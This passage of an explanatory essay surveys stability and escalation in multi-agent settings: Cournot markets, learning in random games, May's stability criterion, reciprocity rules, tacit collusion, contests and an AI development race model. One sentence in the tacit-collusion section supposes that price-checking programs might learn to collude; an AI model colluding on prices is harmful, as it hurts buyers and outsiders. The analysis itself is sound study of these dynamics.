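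A stable market can still serve buyers poorly. Villanova and colleagues constructed a case in which the equilibrium is stable under continuous adjustment with any number of sellers, yet the price rises each time another seller enters. The case requires an unusual cost pattern in which each additional unit costs more to make when a seller produces less, so dividing the market among more sellers wastes money.

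### Large newcomers and small ones

Puu objects to how Theocharis's model adds sellers. Unit costs in the model never rise with output, so each new seller could supply the whole market by itself. But economists who ask whether competition is stable usually want to compare a few large sellers with many small ones.

He therefore gave the industry a fixed total capacity and divided it equally among *n* identical sellers, whose costs rise steeply as they approach their limits. Each seller's response to its rivals then shrinks as *n* grows. As *n* approaches infinity, the combined response does not vanish, but it is too small to destabilize the market. The multiplier approaches −½, the same as for Theocharis's pair, if the sellers only break even, and is closer to zero if they earn a profit. The market would become unstable only if the industry's fixed costs exceeded four-thirds of consumers'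 total spending on the product, and no seller could stay in business with such losses.

This is the market version of a nation dividing a fixed total reaction among its rivals, and the number of firms cancels out in much the same way. Puu presents it as the resolution of the paradox, which seems right for his question about the path from monopoly to perfect competition. Palander's arithmetic still holds for a market that each new firm is able to flood.

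### Sellers with different rules

All the sellers so far use the same decision rule. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) lets the rules differ and finds that adding competitors may then widen the range of conditions under which the market settles.

Extending the example with straight-line demand shows how that can happen. Suppose a fifth seller joins, correctly foresees what the other four will produce this period, and replies to that. If the four each produce one unit too many, the newcomer cuts its output by two units. Each of the four then sees its rivals producing only one unit too many in total, and next period it produces half a unit too little. The fifth seller has changed the multiplier from −1½ to −½, so swings that would have grown now die out quickly. In general, *k* sellers with foresight can keep a market stable as long as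 fewer than 3(*k* + 1) others follow the simple rule.

Foresight probably costs money, though, for market research or staff time. While the market is calm, the simple rule earns the same revenue at lower cost, so sellers have reason to switch to it. When enough of them have switched, the swings return and foresight is worth its cost again. In models where sellers choose between the two rules according to recent profits, the resulting fluctuations are smaller than if everyone used the simple rule, but they can be chaotic, unlike those in Theocharis's model.

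Cánovas and colleagues also doubt that real sellers would keep using the simple rule. Firms would soon notice that they were all shutting down every second period, and one of them could profit by producing while the others were shut down. This suggests that agents who learn from experience would reach an equilibrium.

### A learning rule with many players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, tested this supposition on games in general. They used a simplified form of experience-weighted attraction, a rule that economists developed to describe how people learn in laboratory games. Each player keeps a score for every action open to it. After each round, it multiplies the old scores by 1 − *α* and adds what each action would have earned, on average, against the other players' current behaviour. It then chooses action *i* with probability

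exp(*βQᵢ*) / Σₖ exp(*βQₖ*)

where *Qᵢ* is the score of action *i* and the sum runs over all its actions.

The memory-loss rate *α* runs from 0, where a player remembers every round equally, to 1, where it remembers only the last. The intensity of choice *β* sets how strongly the scores affect behaviour. At *β* = 0 the player ignores them and picks at random, and as *β* grows it comes to pick the highest-scoring action every time. Cournot's sellers also fit this scheme, because replying as well as possible to the last round is a limiting case of this kind of learning, as Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) point out in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*.

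When players learn slowly, only the ratio of the two parameters, *β*/*α*, matters. Suppose one action consistently yields one unit more than another. Its lead in the scores levels off at 1/*α*, so the odds of choosing it settle at exp(*β*/*α*) to 1. Those odds are about 2.7 to 1 when *β*/*α* is 1 and about 148 to 1 when it is 5. The ratio therefore acts like a reaction coefficient, and a player with a long memory and a high intensity of choice responds strongly to a small but lasting advantage.

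Sanders and colleagues generated games at random. They drew each player's payoff for every combination of actions from a normal distribution and kept the payoffs fixed while the players learned. A parameter, Γ, sets how far the players' interests conflict. At Γ = −1 the payoffs in every outcome add up to zero, so whatever one player gains the others lose. At Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and above zero, outcomes that are good for one player tend to be good for the others.

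A game with ten players and ten actions each needs a table of a hundred billion payoffs, so the simulations stopped at five players, with only four actions each. For larger groups, the researchers used methods from the physics of disordered materials to calculate the boundary of stability when the number of actions is very large. This boundary matched simulations of two players with fifty actions well. For five players with four actions, it followed the right pattern but predicted somewhat more instability than the simulations showed.

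Players who forget quickly relative to their intensity of choice reach a single equilibrium wherever they start. As players join, they have to forget faster and faster for this to happen. For unrelated payoffs, the condition is

*α*/*β* > √(*e*(*p* − 1))

where *p* is the number of players and *e* is about 2.718. The ratio has to exceed 1.6 for two players, 2.3 for three, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred. Whatever the players' memory and intensity of choice, some number of players is too many. In this sense the region of convergence shrinks towards nothing, and Sanders and colleagues suggest that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players.

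That conclusion has the same weakness as the claims about three nations and three giant sellers. In a random game, every player affects every other, and a player's payoffs stay about equally sensitive to each rival as more rivals are added. A player's total exposure to other players' changes therefore rises with the number of players. The calculation doesn't separate the effect of numbers from that of total exposure, though it shows that total exposure is enough to cause the result.

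### Chaos between two players

Two players are enough to produce chaos. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied rock-paper-scissors between two players who adjust how often they make each move. In the zero-sum version, learning could be regular or chaotic, depending on the players' starting strategies. Physicists call this kind of chaos Hamiltonian, after the equations for mechanical systems without friction. The players' strategies neither settle down nor swing ever wider.

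Forgetting is the missing friction in this case. *Coupled Replicator Equations*, a more general treatment of the same kind of learning, links the frictionless behaviour to perfect memory. When memory decays, the systems are generally no longer frictionless, and they can also show repeating cycles and ordinary chaos.

Sanders and colleagues find that two-player zero-sum games are the least prone to chaos of the competitive games they study. With two players, chaos appears only in the limit where the ratio of memory loss to intensity of choice goes to zero, which is where Sato and colleagues found it. If any memory loss remains, the two players reach an equilibrium. With three or more players, chaos occurs over a range of values of this ratio, and the range widens as players are added.

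Part of the explanation may be that any two players in a zero-sum game are less opposed when the group is larger. With only two players, the correlation between their payoffs is −1. With three, the correlation between any two is only −½, since one player's loss can be a gain for either of the others. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, had already found that two players become less likely to settle as their interests move from exact opposition towards being unrelated. Adding a third player to a zero-sum game shifts every pair in the same direction.

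In games that are not zero-sum, the behaviour of two players can be highly chaotic. Galla and Farmer gave two players fifty possible moves each and found both cycles and chaos over much of the range of parameters. In the most irregular cases, a move could be very likely for a while and then fall to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², so that the player had in practice abandoned it. They argue that no learning rule could predict such behaviour from past data, because it varies in too many independent ways.

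Pangallo and colleagues found chaos even when each player has only two actions. This happens only in games where the best replies form a cycle, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first player switches to heads to match, the second switches to tails to escape, and so on. If both adjust quickly, they keep chasing each other indefinitely. But with so few actions, play stays close to a regular cycle, which an observant opponent could learn to exploit.

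Two players are enough for chaos, and extra players make it common and harder to predict. How common it is in practice depends on the memory and intensity of real players. Galla and Farmer compared their parameters with values estimated from experiments on people playing simple games, and thought that real decisions may well fall near or inside the chaotic region. The comparison is rather loose because those games had few possible moves.

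### Not settling and escalating

None of this is runaway escalation, because nothing in these games can accumulate as it can in an arms race. A player's strategy is a set of probabilities, which can't rise above 1, and the table of payoffs is fixed before play begins. However chaotic the learning becomes, no player can stake, spend or lose more in a round than the table allows.

In this research, "failing to converge" can describe different outcomes. Sanders and colleagues find that when players' interests are broadly aligned and their memories are long, they settle on one of several equilibria, depending on where they start. This counts as a failure to converge to a unique equilibrium, and the region where it happens grows with the number of players, but the players neither cycle nor escalate. In some other runs, play looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled into an equilibrium.

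Chaos can still do damage. In the chaotic games, the players' payoffs fluctuated in bursts separated by calm, and the bursts were more pronounced with more than two players. Prices in financial markets show a similar pattern. If the payoffs were money and some players had borrowed, a burst could ruin them and force sales that affect everyone else. That damage would come from a second feedback loop, through debt, which the games don't include.

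### Who is connected to whom

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, questioned the assumption that every player affects every other. They placed learning agents on a network, where each agent plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. The agents learn by a version of Q-learning closely related to the rule above. Each agent's exploration rate *T* sets how readily it tries actions that look worse, and has much the same effect as *α*/*β*.

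They proved that the agents converge to a unique equilibrium if each one's exploration rate satisfies

*T* > *δ* × (number of neighbours)

Here *δ* is the most that an agent's reward from any action can change when one neighbour switches actions. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so an exploration rate just above 2*δ* is enough for any number of agents. If every agent is connected to every other, the required rate grows with the total number of agents. With a hundred agents, each has 99 neighbours and needs a rate above 99*δ*.

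In a star network, where one central agent deals with all the others, the hub needs a high exploration rate and the others need only a low one. A central platform or a dominant dealer might be such a hub. Under this condition, adding agents at the edge would raise the exploration rate the hub needs without changing the rate the others need.

These conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Agents that explore less than the formula requires may still converge, so a fully connected network is not necessarily unstable below 99*δ*. Exploration also has a drawback, because the agents reach what game theorists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur. At very high exploration rates, the agents are effectively choosing at random. A hundred fully connected agents could therefore be stable mainly because they had almost stopped responding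 to one another. Hussain and colleagues address this with a procedure for lowering the exploration rates towards the smallest values that keep learning stable.

If every pair of neighbours on Hussain's networks plays a zero-sum game, the agents converge at any positive exploration rate, however many there are and however densely they are connected. In the random games, three players were enough to lose that guarantee. The results differ because of how the payoffs combine. On Hussain's networks, what an agent wins from one neighbour doesn't depend on what a third agent does, so adding agents only adds separate two-player games, which has little effect on convergence. In the random games, convergence can fail because the third player's choice can change which action is best against the second.

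### Size, density and strength

Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, worked out in 1972 how these factors trade off in large random systems. Ecologists had tended to believe that ecosystems with more species were more stable. In *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?*, May considered *S* species that each return to equilibrium at a rate of 1 if left alone. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, and the effects are random, as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical size of *σ*. When *S* is large, the system is almost certain to be stable if

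*σ*√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certain to be unstable otherwise.

The product *SC* is the average number of links per species. If *σ* is 0.1, a system where everything affects everything can have about a hundred members before it becomes unstable. If only a tenth of the possible links exist, it can have about a thousand. If each member has ten links however large the system gets, *SC* stays at ten and size does not affect stability.

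Sanders and Hussain agree more than their conclusions suggest. For unrelated payoffs, the condition of Sanders and colleagues amounts to (*β*/*α*)√(*e*(*p* − 1)) < 1, which again multiplies a strength of response by the square root of a number of links. Their players are all connected, so each added player gives every other player one more link. In Hussain's ring, each agent has two links however many agents there are.

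May's condition applies only to small disturbances near an equilibrium and doesn't show whether an unstable system will cycle, collapse or settle somewhere else. It also assumes that the links are random. Some links push up and others push down, so they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows only with the square root of their number. If all the links push upwards, as in Richardson's arms race, nothing cancels. With the same link strength of 0.1 and restraint of 1, the limit falls from about a hundred members to eleven.

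## Tit-for-tat in pairs and in larger groups

Retaliation can also pass a disturbance from one agent to another. Game theorists usually study it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

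When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. Tit-for-tat is a rule that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous for its success in computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Two players who follow it will cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake.

### One mistake

Suppose Alice means to cooperate but defects by accident. In the next round Bob copies her defection while she copies his cooperation, and in the round after that their roles reverse. They keep taking turns to defect, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Each defection causes exactly one more, so the loop gain is 1 and the feud neither grows nor fades.

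Only another mistake can end a feud between two tit-for-tat players. In each round of the feud, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the one due to defect cooperates by mistake, both cooperate and the feud is over. If the one due to cooperate defects by mistake, which is equally likely, both keep defecting until one of them cooperates by accident and restarts the feud.

With any small error rate, the pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in each of four states: both cooperate, both defect, only Alice defects, and only Bob defects. The average payoff is (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 2.25. Rarer mistakes don't raise this long-run average. They only make each spell of mutual cooperation, alternating defection or mutual defection last longer, about 50 rounds at an error rate of 1% and about 500 at 0.1%.

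With three players, a rule has to specify what to do when one of the others cooperates and the other defects. A strict player cooperates only if both others did, while a tolerant player cooperates if at least one did. The table shows what happens when the first player defects by mistake in round 1 (C is cooperation and D is defection).

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Three strict players | Three tolerant players |
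|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D C | D C C | D C C |
| 2 | C D | C D D | C C C |
| 3 | D C | D D D | C C C |
| 4 | C D | D D D | C C C |

The three strict players all defect from the third round on. One accidental cooperation is enough to end mutual defection in a pair, but among the strict players it ends only if all three cooperate by accident in the same round. At an error rate of 1%, the three cooperate for about 34 rounds and then defect for about a million.

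Among three tolerant players, by contrast, cooperation breaks down only if all three defect by accident in the same round, and one accidental cooperation is enough to restore it two rounds later. The strict and tolerant groups both have three members, so the difference comes entirely from how they respond to a single defector. The first defection provokes two more among the strict players and none among the tolerant ones. In a pair, it provokes one.

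### Cures for a pair

Generous tit-for-tat ends feuds by sometimes cooperating after a defection, with probability *q*. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates. If *q* is too high, the other player can profit by defecting deliberately. A single defection gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. If generous tit-for-tat retaliates in the next round, the defector loses 3 − 0 = 3 points. The expected loss is at least as large as the gain if 3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, so *q* can be at most 1/3.

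There is a second limit, because constant defection mustn't pay either. A player who always defects against a generous one averages 5*q* + (1 − *q*) points, which stays at or below 3 as long as *q* is at most 1/2. If *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* stand for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the most forgiving safe rule is

*q* = the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

For these payoffs, the probability of forgiving a defection is 1/3. Each defection then provokes another with probability 2/3, so a mistake leads to two further defections on average before cooperation resumes. With an error rate of 1%, each player defects in about 3% of rounds instead of half. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves, for a broad class of rules, that play between two generous players can settle only on mutual cooperation.

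A contrite player restores cooperation without relying on chance, by accepting retaliation for its own mistake. After Alice defects by accident, Bob defects once, she cooperates anyway, and both cooperate in the third round. Because Bob still retaliates in full, a deliberate defector can't exploit the rule. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes a similar rule, which switches from tit-for-tat to its opposite after the player's own error. But Alice has to know that she made the mistake. If she cooperated and Bob misread her move, she will take his retaliation for an unprovoked defection.

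### Retaliation that hits everyone

Researchers usually model cooperation in groups with a public goods game. Each player can put a token into a shared pool, which is then multiplied and divided equally among all the players. A player who withholds a token to punish Alice also punishes Charlie, who did nothing wrong. Charlie may then treat this as a new defection and respond to it.

Murase and Baek (2018), in *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, explain why contrition fails in larger groups. After one player defects by mistake, the others all defect in response. The first player can make amends by cooperating, but the others have now seen each other defect, so each keeps defecting in self-defence and cooperation doesn't return.

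Murase and Baek looked for three-player rules that meet two conditions. If all three players follow the rule, they must cooperate almost all the time despite rare mistakes. A player who follows it must also never earn less in the long run than either of the others, whatever they do. Of the roughly 1.1 trillion rules that depend on the last two rounds, about 3.5 million met the second condition, but none met both. The best of those 3.5 million kept all three players cooperating only about an eighth of the time. At least 256 rules that depend on the last three rounds met both conditions.

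For larger groups they proved that a memory of at least *n* rounds is necessary. Players who protect themselves must keep defecting while anyone else does, so a group of *n* can leave mutual defection only when at least *n* − 1 of them cooperate by accident at once. To cooperate nearly all the time, the group must therefore recover from *n* − 1 accidental defections. One player might make all of these in a row, and that player needs to remember *n* rounds to recognise them as its own mistakes and make up for them.

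Large groups can still recover if their members can follow such rules. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) gives a strategy for any number of players. Players who follow it cooperate if everyone did, accept punishment for their own mistakes, punish other players' defections, take any chance to restore cooperation, and defect in all other cases.

A simpler alternative is the all-or-none rule, under which players cooperate only if everyone made the same move in the last round. After one mistake, everyone defects once and then cooperates again, however large the group. But a player that always defects gets the others' cooperation every second round. In a two-player game with the payoffs above, it would average 3 points per round, the same as it would earn by cooperating.

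Players can also respond to the group's average. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) describes proportional tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the previous round. After one defection, each of the other *n* − 1 players defects with probability 1/(*n* − 1). One defection therefore causes one more on average in a group of any size, just as in a pair.

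With three or more players, the number of defectors then drifts at random until everyone is cooperating or everyone is defecting. After a single mistake, the expected number of defectors stays at one, so the probability that everyone ends up defecting is 1/*n*. Larger groups make proportionally more mistakes, which cancels the lower chance that each mistake spreads to everyone. If mistakes are rare, such a group cooperates about half the time, whether it has three members or a hundred. As in an arms race with divided attention, the number of agents has no effect when each responds to the average.

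### Reciprocity as groups grow

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concluded in 1988 that reciprocity is likely to evolve only in quite small groups. Their model draws groups of *n* players at random from a large population. Players cooperate if at least *k* of the others did so in the last round, and rules that earn more become more common. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) uses the same model.

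One obstacle to cooperation is finding other reciprocators. Strict players can keep cooperating only if everyone else in the group is also a reciprocator. If 10% of the population are strict and the rest always defect, a strict player meets another in one pair out of ten. In a group of four, the other three are all strict one time in a thousand, and in a group of ten, the other nine are all strict one time in a billion. Tolerant players need fewer reciprocating partners, but a defector can take advantage of them indefinitely.

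Mistakes are another obstacle, because larger groups make more of them. A group of *n* players gets through a round without a mistake with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is each player's error rate. Under the strictest rule, a 1% error rate means that cooperation lasts about 50 rounds in a pair, ten or eleven in a group of ten, and fewer than two in a group of a hundred. *Reciprocity*, a review of research on people and other animals, cites calculations that reciprocity is unlikely to evolve in groups of four if individuals err 2% of the time. People probably err far more often than that. In experiments, people who had to keep track of ten partners misremembered more than 20% of those partners' past moves.

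Choi and Huhh found that mistakes can also help cooperation. Without them, tolerant players in a strict population behave exactly like everyone else, so they can spread by chance until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. With mistakes, tolerant players keep cooperating after the strict ones have stopped and do worse as a result, so they no longer spread. Mistakes also protect a tolerant population, because a permanent defector uses up part of the group's tolerance, so fewer mistakes are needed to end the cooperation it exploits. Each level of tolerance therefore has its own range of error rates at which defectors can't invade, and more tolerant rules need more mistakes. This stability against invasion doesn't make cooperation last.

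Hilbe and colleagues attribute the effect of group size to generosity. They measure a rule's generosity by a number *s*. If a player using the rule loses 1 point compared with full cooperation, the other players lose *s* points on average. At *s* = 1 the rule is proportional tit-for-tat, and lower values are more generous.

Now put one permanent defector among *n* − 1 generous players who each lose *L* points. From the position of any one of them, the other players must lose (*n* − 1)*sL* in total. The other *n* − 2 generous players account for (*n* − 2)*L* of this, which leaves the defector with a loss of

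[(*n* − 1)*s* − (*n* − 2)]*L*

This is positive only if *s* is above (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1). In a pair any positive *s* is enough, but *s* must be above 1/2 for three players and above 8/9 for ten. In larger groups the players who did nothing wrong bear so much of the average loss that the defector may come out ahead. With *s* set at 0.8, the condition holds only in groups smaller than six, and in simulations generous rules were the most common only in those groups. In groups of eight, selfish rules took over.

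Two objections limit the conclusions we can draw about real groups. The blog post *The role of reciprocity* (2012) points out that most reciprocal relationships involve two parties, even within a large organisation. A company of a thousand people may hold together through many overlapping pairs, in which each person can reward or punish just the other. Hilbe and colleagues also list additional pairwise dealings, alliances and central institutions as ways for large groups to sustain cooperation.

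The other objection is that real cooperation is often a matter of degree. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* lets players vary how much they contribute, and finds that reciprocity can take hold from a much wider range of starting points. But reciprocators can realistically invade a population of defectors only when the return on contributions is close to the highest the model allows. The paper concludes that graded responses make reciprocity in large groups easier only under unusual circumstances.

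### When retaliation grows

The feuds above can spread through a group, but no act of retaliation can be more severe than the last, because players can only cooperate or defect. For retaliation to escalate, players need moves that vary in strength, such as tariffs or blows.

Retaliation between two players grows when the product of their response ratios exceeds 1, as with the booksellers' pricing rules. If Alice returns 1.5 units of harm for each unit she suffers and Bob returns 0.8, a blow of one unit grows to about six units after ten full rounds. If Bob returns 0.6 instead, the same blow shrinks to about a third of a unit. People in laboratory experiments tend to hit back harder than they were hit, which would put both ratios above 1.

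A graded rule can also be designed so that retaliation never grows. *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* describes one such rule, "raise the stakes", under which a player contributes more after mutual cooperation. If its partner contributed less than it did, the player lowers its own contribution only to the partner's level.

The effect of adding players depends on whether they can retaliate only against whoever harmed them. If they can, and each returns 0.6 units of harm for every unit it receives, a large group is a collection of separate pairs, and every feud fades. If each player instead does 0.6 units of harm to every other player for each unit it suffers, whatever the source, the arithmetic is the same as in Richardson's arms race, and a feud that would fade between two players grows among three.

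### The threat of a price war

Retaliation can also support cooperation that harms outsiders. Sellers may keep prices high without any explicit agreement because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) work out how patient sellers must be to sustain this.

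Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product at the same unit cost and share a total profit of *π* per period. Each values a dollar of profit in the next period at *δ* dollars today, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. A seller that keeps to the high price earns *π*/*n* in every period, which is worth

(*π*/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *π*/[*n*(1 − *δ*)]

A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit *π* once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns a profit again. Keeping to the high price is worth at least as much if

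*δ* ≥ (*n* − 1)/*n*

The required patience is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four. The threat of a price war deters each seller less when there are more of them, because each has a smaller share of the profit to lose and a larger share to take from the others by undercutting them.

The sellers' sizes matter as well as their number. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a seller with a market share *s* needs a patience of at least 1 − *s*. If two sellers divide the market 80 to 20, the smaller one needs a patience of 0.8, the same as each of five equal sellers. They add that unequal shares usually reflect differences in costs or products, and that these differences themselves affect collusion.

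The condition also depends heavily on how quickly rivals respond. The interest rate per period must be at most 1/(*n* − 1), where a period is the time rivals take to respond to a price cut. At an interest rate of 10% a year, up to eleven sellers can sustain the high price if rivals take a year to respond. If they respond within a day, the limit is above 3,800. Programs that check prices constantly would therefore easily meet the condition in almost any market, but simulations are needed to show whether they learn to collude.

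Patience alone therefore can't explain why collusion should be confined to a few sellers. Another reason, according to Ivaldi and colleagues, is that a common understanding about prices and market shares is harder to reach with more sellers. They call this intuitive but note that economists have written little about it. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) provide some support. They adjusted the payoffs in an experiment so that groups of every size needed the same minimum patience, and people still cooperated less in larger groups.

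The threat must also be credible, meaning that sellers would want to carry it out if somebody cheated. It is credible in this example because a seller gains nothing by charging more than cost once the others charge no more than cost. But a permanent price war is as unforgiving as the strict rule for three players, and a seller that mistook a rival's clearance sale for cheating would end the collusion for good. A temporary price war avoids this, but a cheater must lose more from the price war than it gained by cheating.

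Prosecuted cartels tend to be larger than this reasoning would suggest. Davies and Olczak found an average of six members, often of very unequal size. Members of a cartel can talk to one another, which makes it easier to agree on prices and clear up misunderstandings. Davies and Olczak warn that the evidence is indirect, and a sample of prosecuted cartels leaves out every group of sellers that the authorities didn't catch.

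## Contests for a single prize

Feuds and price wars depend on how each side responds to the other, but rivals for a single prize can escalate without any rule of retaliation, because each spends more to improve its own chance of winning. Economists have mostly studied such contests among bidders, firms and states. Their results apply to automated agents only by analogy, which is closest for programs built or trained to maximise their own winnings.

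### The dollar auction

Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971) describes an auction for a dollar bill in which the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest wins the dollar. Suppose Alice has bid 95 cents and Bob has bid a dollar. Alice loses 95 cents if she stops, but only 5 cents if she bids $1.05 and wins (Conversable Economist, *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011). Bob then faces the same choice. Neither can take back a bid, so the choice looks the same at $5 as at 50 cents.

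Perfectly rational bidders can end up bidding more than a dollar for a dollar. If bids rise in steps of five cents, each raise adds ten cents to what the bidder has to pay. If the other bidder gives up 10% of the time, the raise also gives a 10% chance of winning the dollar, which is worth ten cents. When both bidders give up with that probability at every turn, neither can do better by changing strategy. Each raise is then followed by another with probability 0.9. The auction always ends, but of the auctions that get a second bid, about one in seven goes past a dollar and one in sixty goes past two dollars.

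O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, found a solution in which the bidding doesn't escalate. He assumed two players with limited budgets who bid in nickels, can't collude or threaten each other, and don't bid when bidding and staying out would leave them equally well off. If each has $2.50, the first player should bid 60 cents and the other should not bid.

Working backwards from a bid of $2.50, which nobody can beat, shows why. If challenged, a player who has bid $1.55 would add another 95 cents to reach $2.50 and win a dollar, so challenging them is pointless. Likewise, challenging a bid of 60 cents is pointless because that player would add 95 cents to reach $1.55.

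This solution requires the players to know each other's budgets exactly. The right opening bid is 95 cents if each has $2.85 but 5 cents if each has $2.90. A player who misjudges the other's budget by a nickel could therefore open much too low and start the escalation the solution is meant to prevent. A player who enjoys making the other one pay could also start it.

Shubik thought "a large crowd is desirable" for the game, but the crowd mainly helps to produce two bids, after which two people can continue the escalation. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, analysed the original rules and found many equilibria in which two bidders escalate until they have competed away their whole expected gain. In other equilibria, three bidders stay in contention, the lowest repeatedly outbids the two leaders, and all three keep some of the gain. A third active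 bidder gives the others a chance to drop out without paying, because only the top two have to pay. Ødegaard and Zheng also proved that no equilibrium earns the auctioneer more than a dollar on average, contrary to Shubik's conjecture.

### Lottery contests

In a lottery contest, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and nobody gets any money back. Suppose the prize is worth *V*, one rival spends *x*, and the others together spend *X*. The first rival's expected gain is

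*V* × *x*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*

It should keep spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings, which means it stops when

*VX*/(*x* + *X*)² = 1

If there are *n* equal rivals, *X* is (*n* − 1)*x* and total spending is *nx*. Substituting these gives

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

The table gives the results for a prize of 100.

| Rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected gain for each |
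|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When there are more rivals, each spends less, but their total spending rises towards the full value of the prize. The second contestant adds the most to the total. A single contestant could win by spending almost nothing, while two together spend half the value of the prize. All later contestants together can add at most the other half.

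How strongly spending affects the chance of winning can matter more than the number of rivals. Suppose each rival's chance is proportional to *x*^*α* instead of *x*, where *x* is its spending, so that a lower *α* makes luck more important. In equilibrium, *n* rivals together spend *α*(*n* − 1)/*n* times the value of the prize. When *α* is ½, ten rivals waste 45% of the prize's value, which is less than the 50% that two rivals waste when *α* is 1.

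These figures describe a costly equilibrium, so they don't by themselves imply runaway feedback. Whether rivals reach that equilibrium depends on timing. The lottery contest has the same equations as Puu's market with fixed consumer spending, so total spending also keeps swinging if four or more rivals all reply at the same time. The swings are limited because the best reply never exceeds a quarter of the prize, but ten rivals who each spend that much together spend two and a half times the prize's value.

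### Wars of attrition

Rivals can also compete by waiting. In a war of attrition, every firm loses money for as long as it stays in, and the last one left wins the prize. Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, studied such contests with many firms, each of which knows only how much the prize is worth to itself. If there is one prize and quitting ends a firm's losses, all but two firms drop out immediately, so only two fight for long, however many entered.

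A firm with two or more rivals wins nothing when just one of them quits. If it plans to hold out for only another minute, it wins only if all of them quit within that minute, which is far less likely than one of them quitting. The chance isn't worth a minute's losses, so the firm does better to leave immediately. The same reasoning then applies to the next weakest firm, and so on until only two remain.

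Having more entrants still makes the fight longer and more costly. The two firms that stay are the ones that value the prize most, and they tend to value it more highly when there are more entrants. The revenue equivalence theorem, an auction-theory result that Klemperer and Bulow also use, implies that the firms' combined losses equal, on average, the second-highest value any of them places on the prize. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, that average is 33 with two entrants, 67 with five and 82 with ten.

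Firms don't drop out this way if they keep losing money after they quit. Such losses can continue when an industry is choosing a technical standard and everyone suffers until it has one. Each firm then quits at a time that doesn't depend on how many others there are or what they do. A race to build a dangerous technology combines features of both cases. A developer that quits stops paying for research but would still suffer from a disaster that another developer caused.

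### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

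A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster, which arises only if the team wins, so it is *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

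*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

and every team chooses complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. In this case the gain from cutting corners doesn't depend on the number of teams. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, and so gives less weight to the accident it might cause. Enmity and the number of teams matter only through their product, so halving the enmity reduces the danger as much as halving the number of teams.

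Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| Importance of skill (*μ*) | Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
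| 1 | 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 17% | 38% |

Information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous in all these cases. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind could lose by being careful. When everyone's capability is known, the winner's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. More teams usually mean a smaller lead, so the danger increases.

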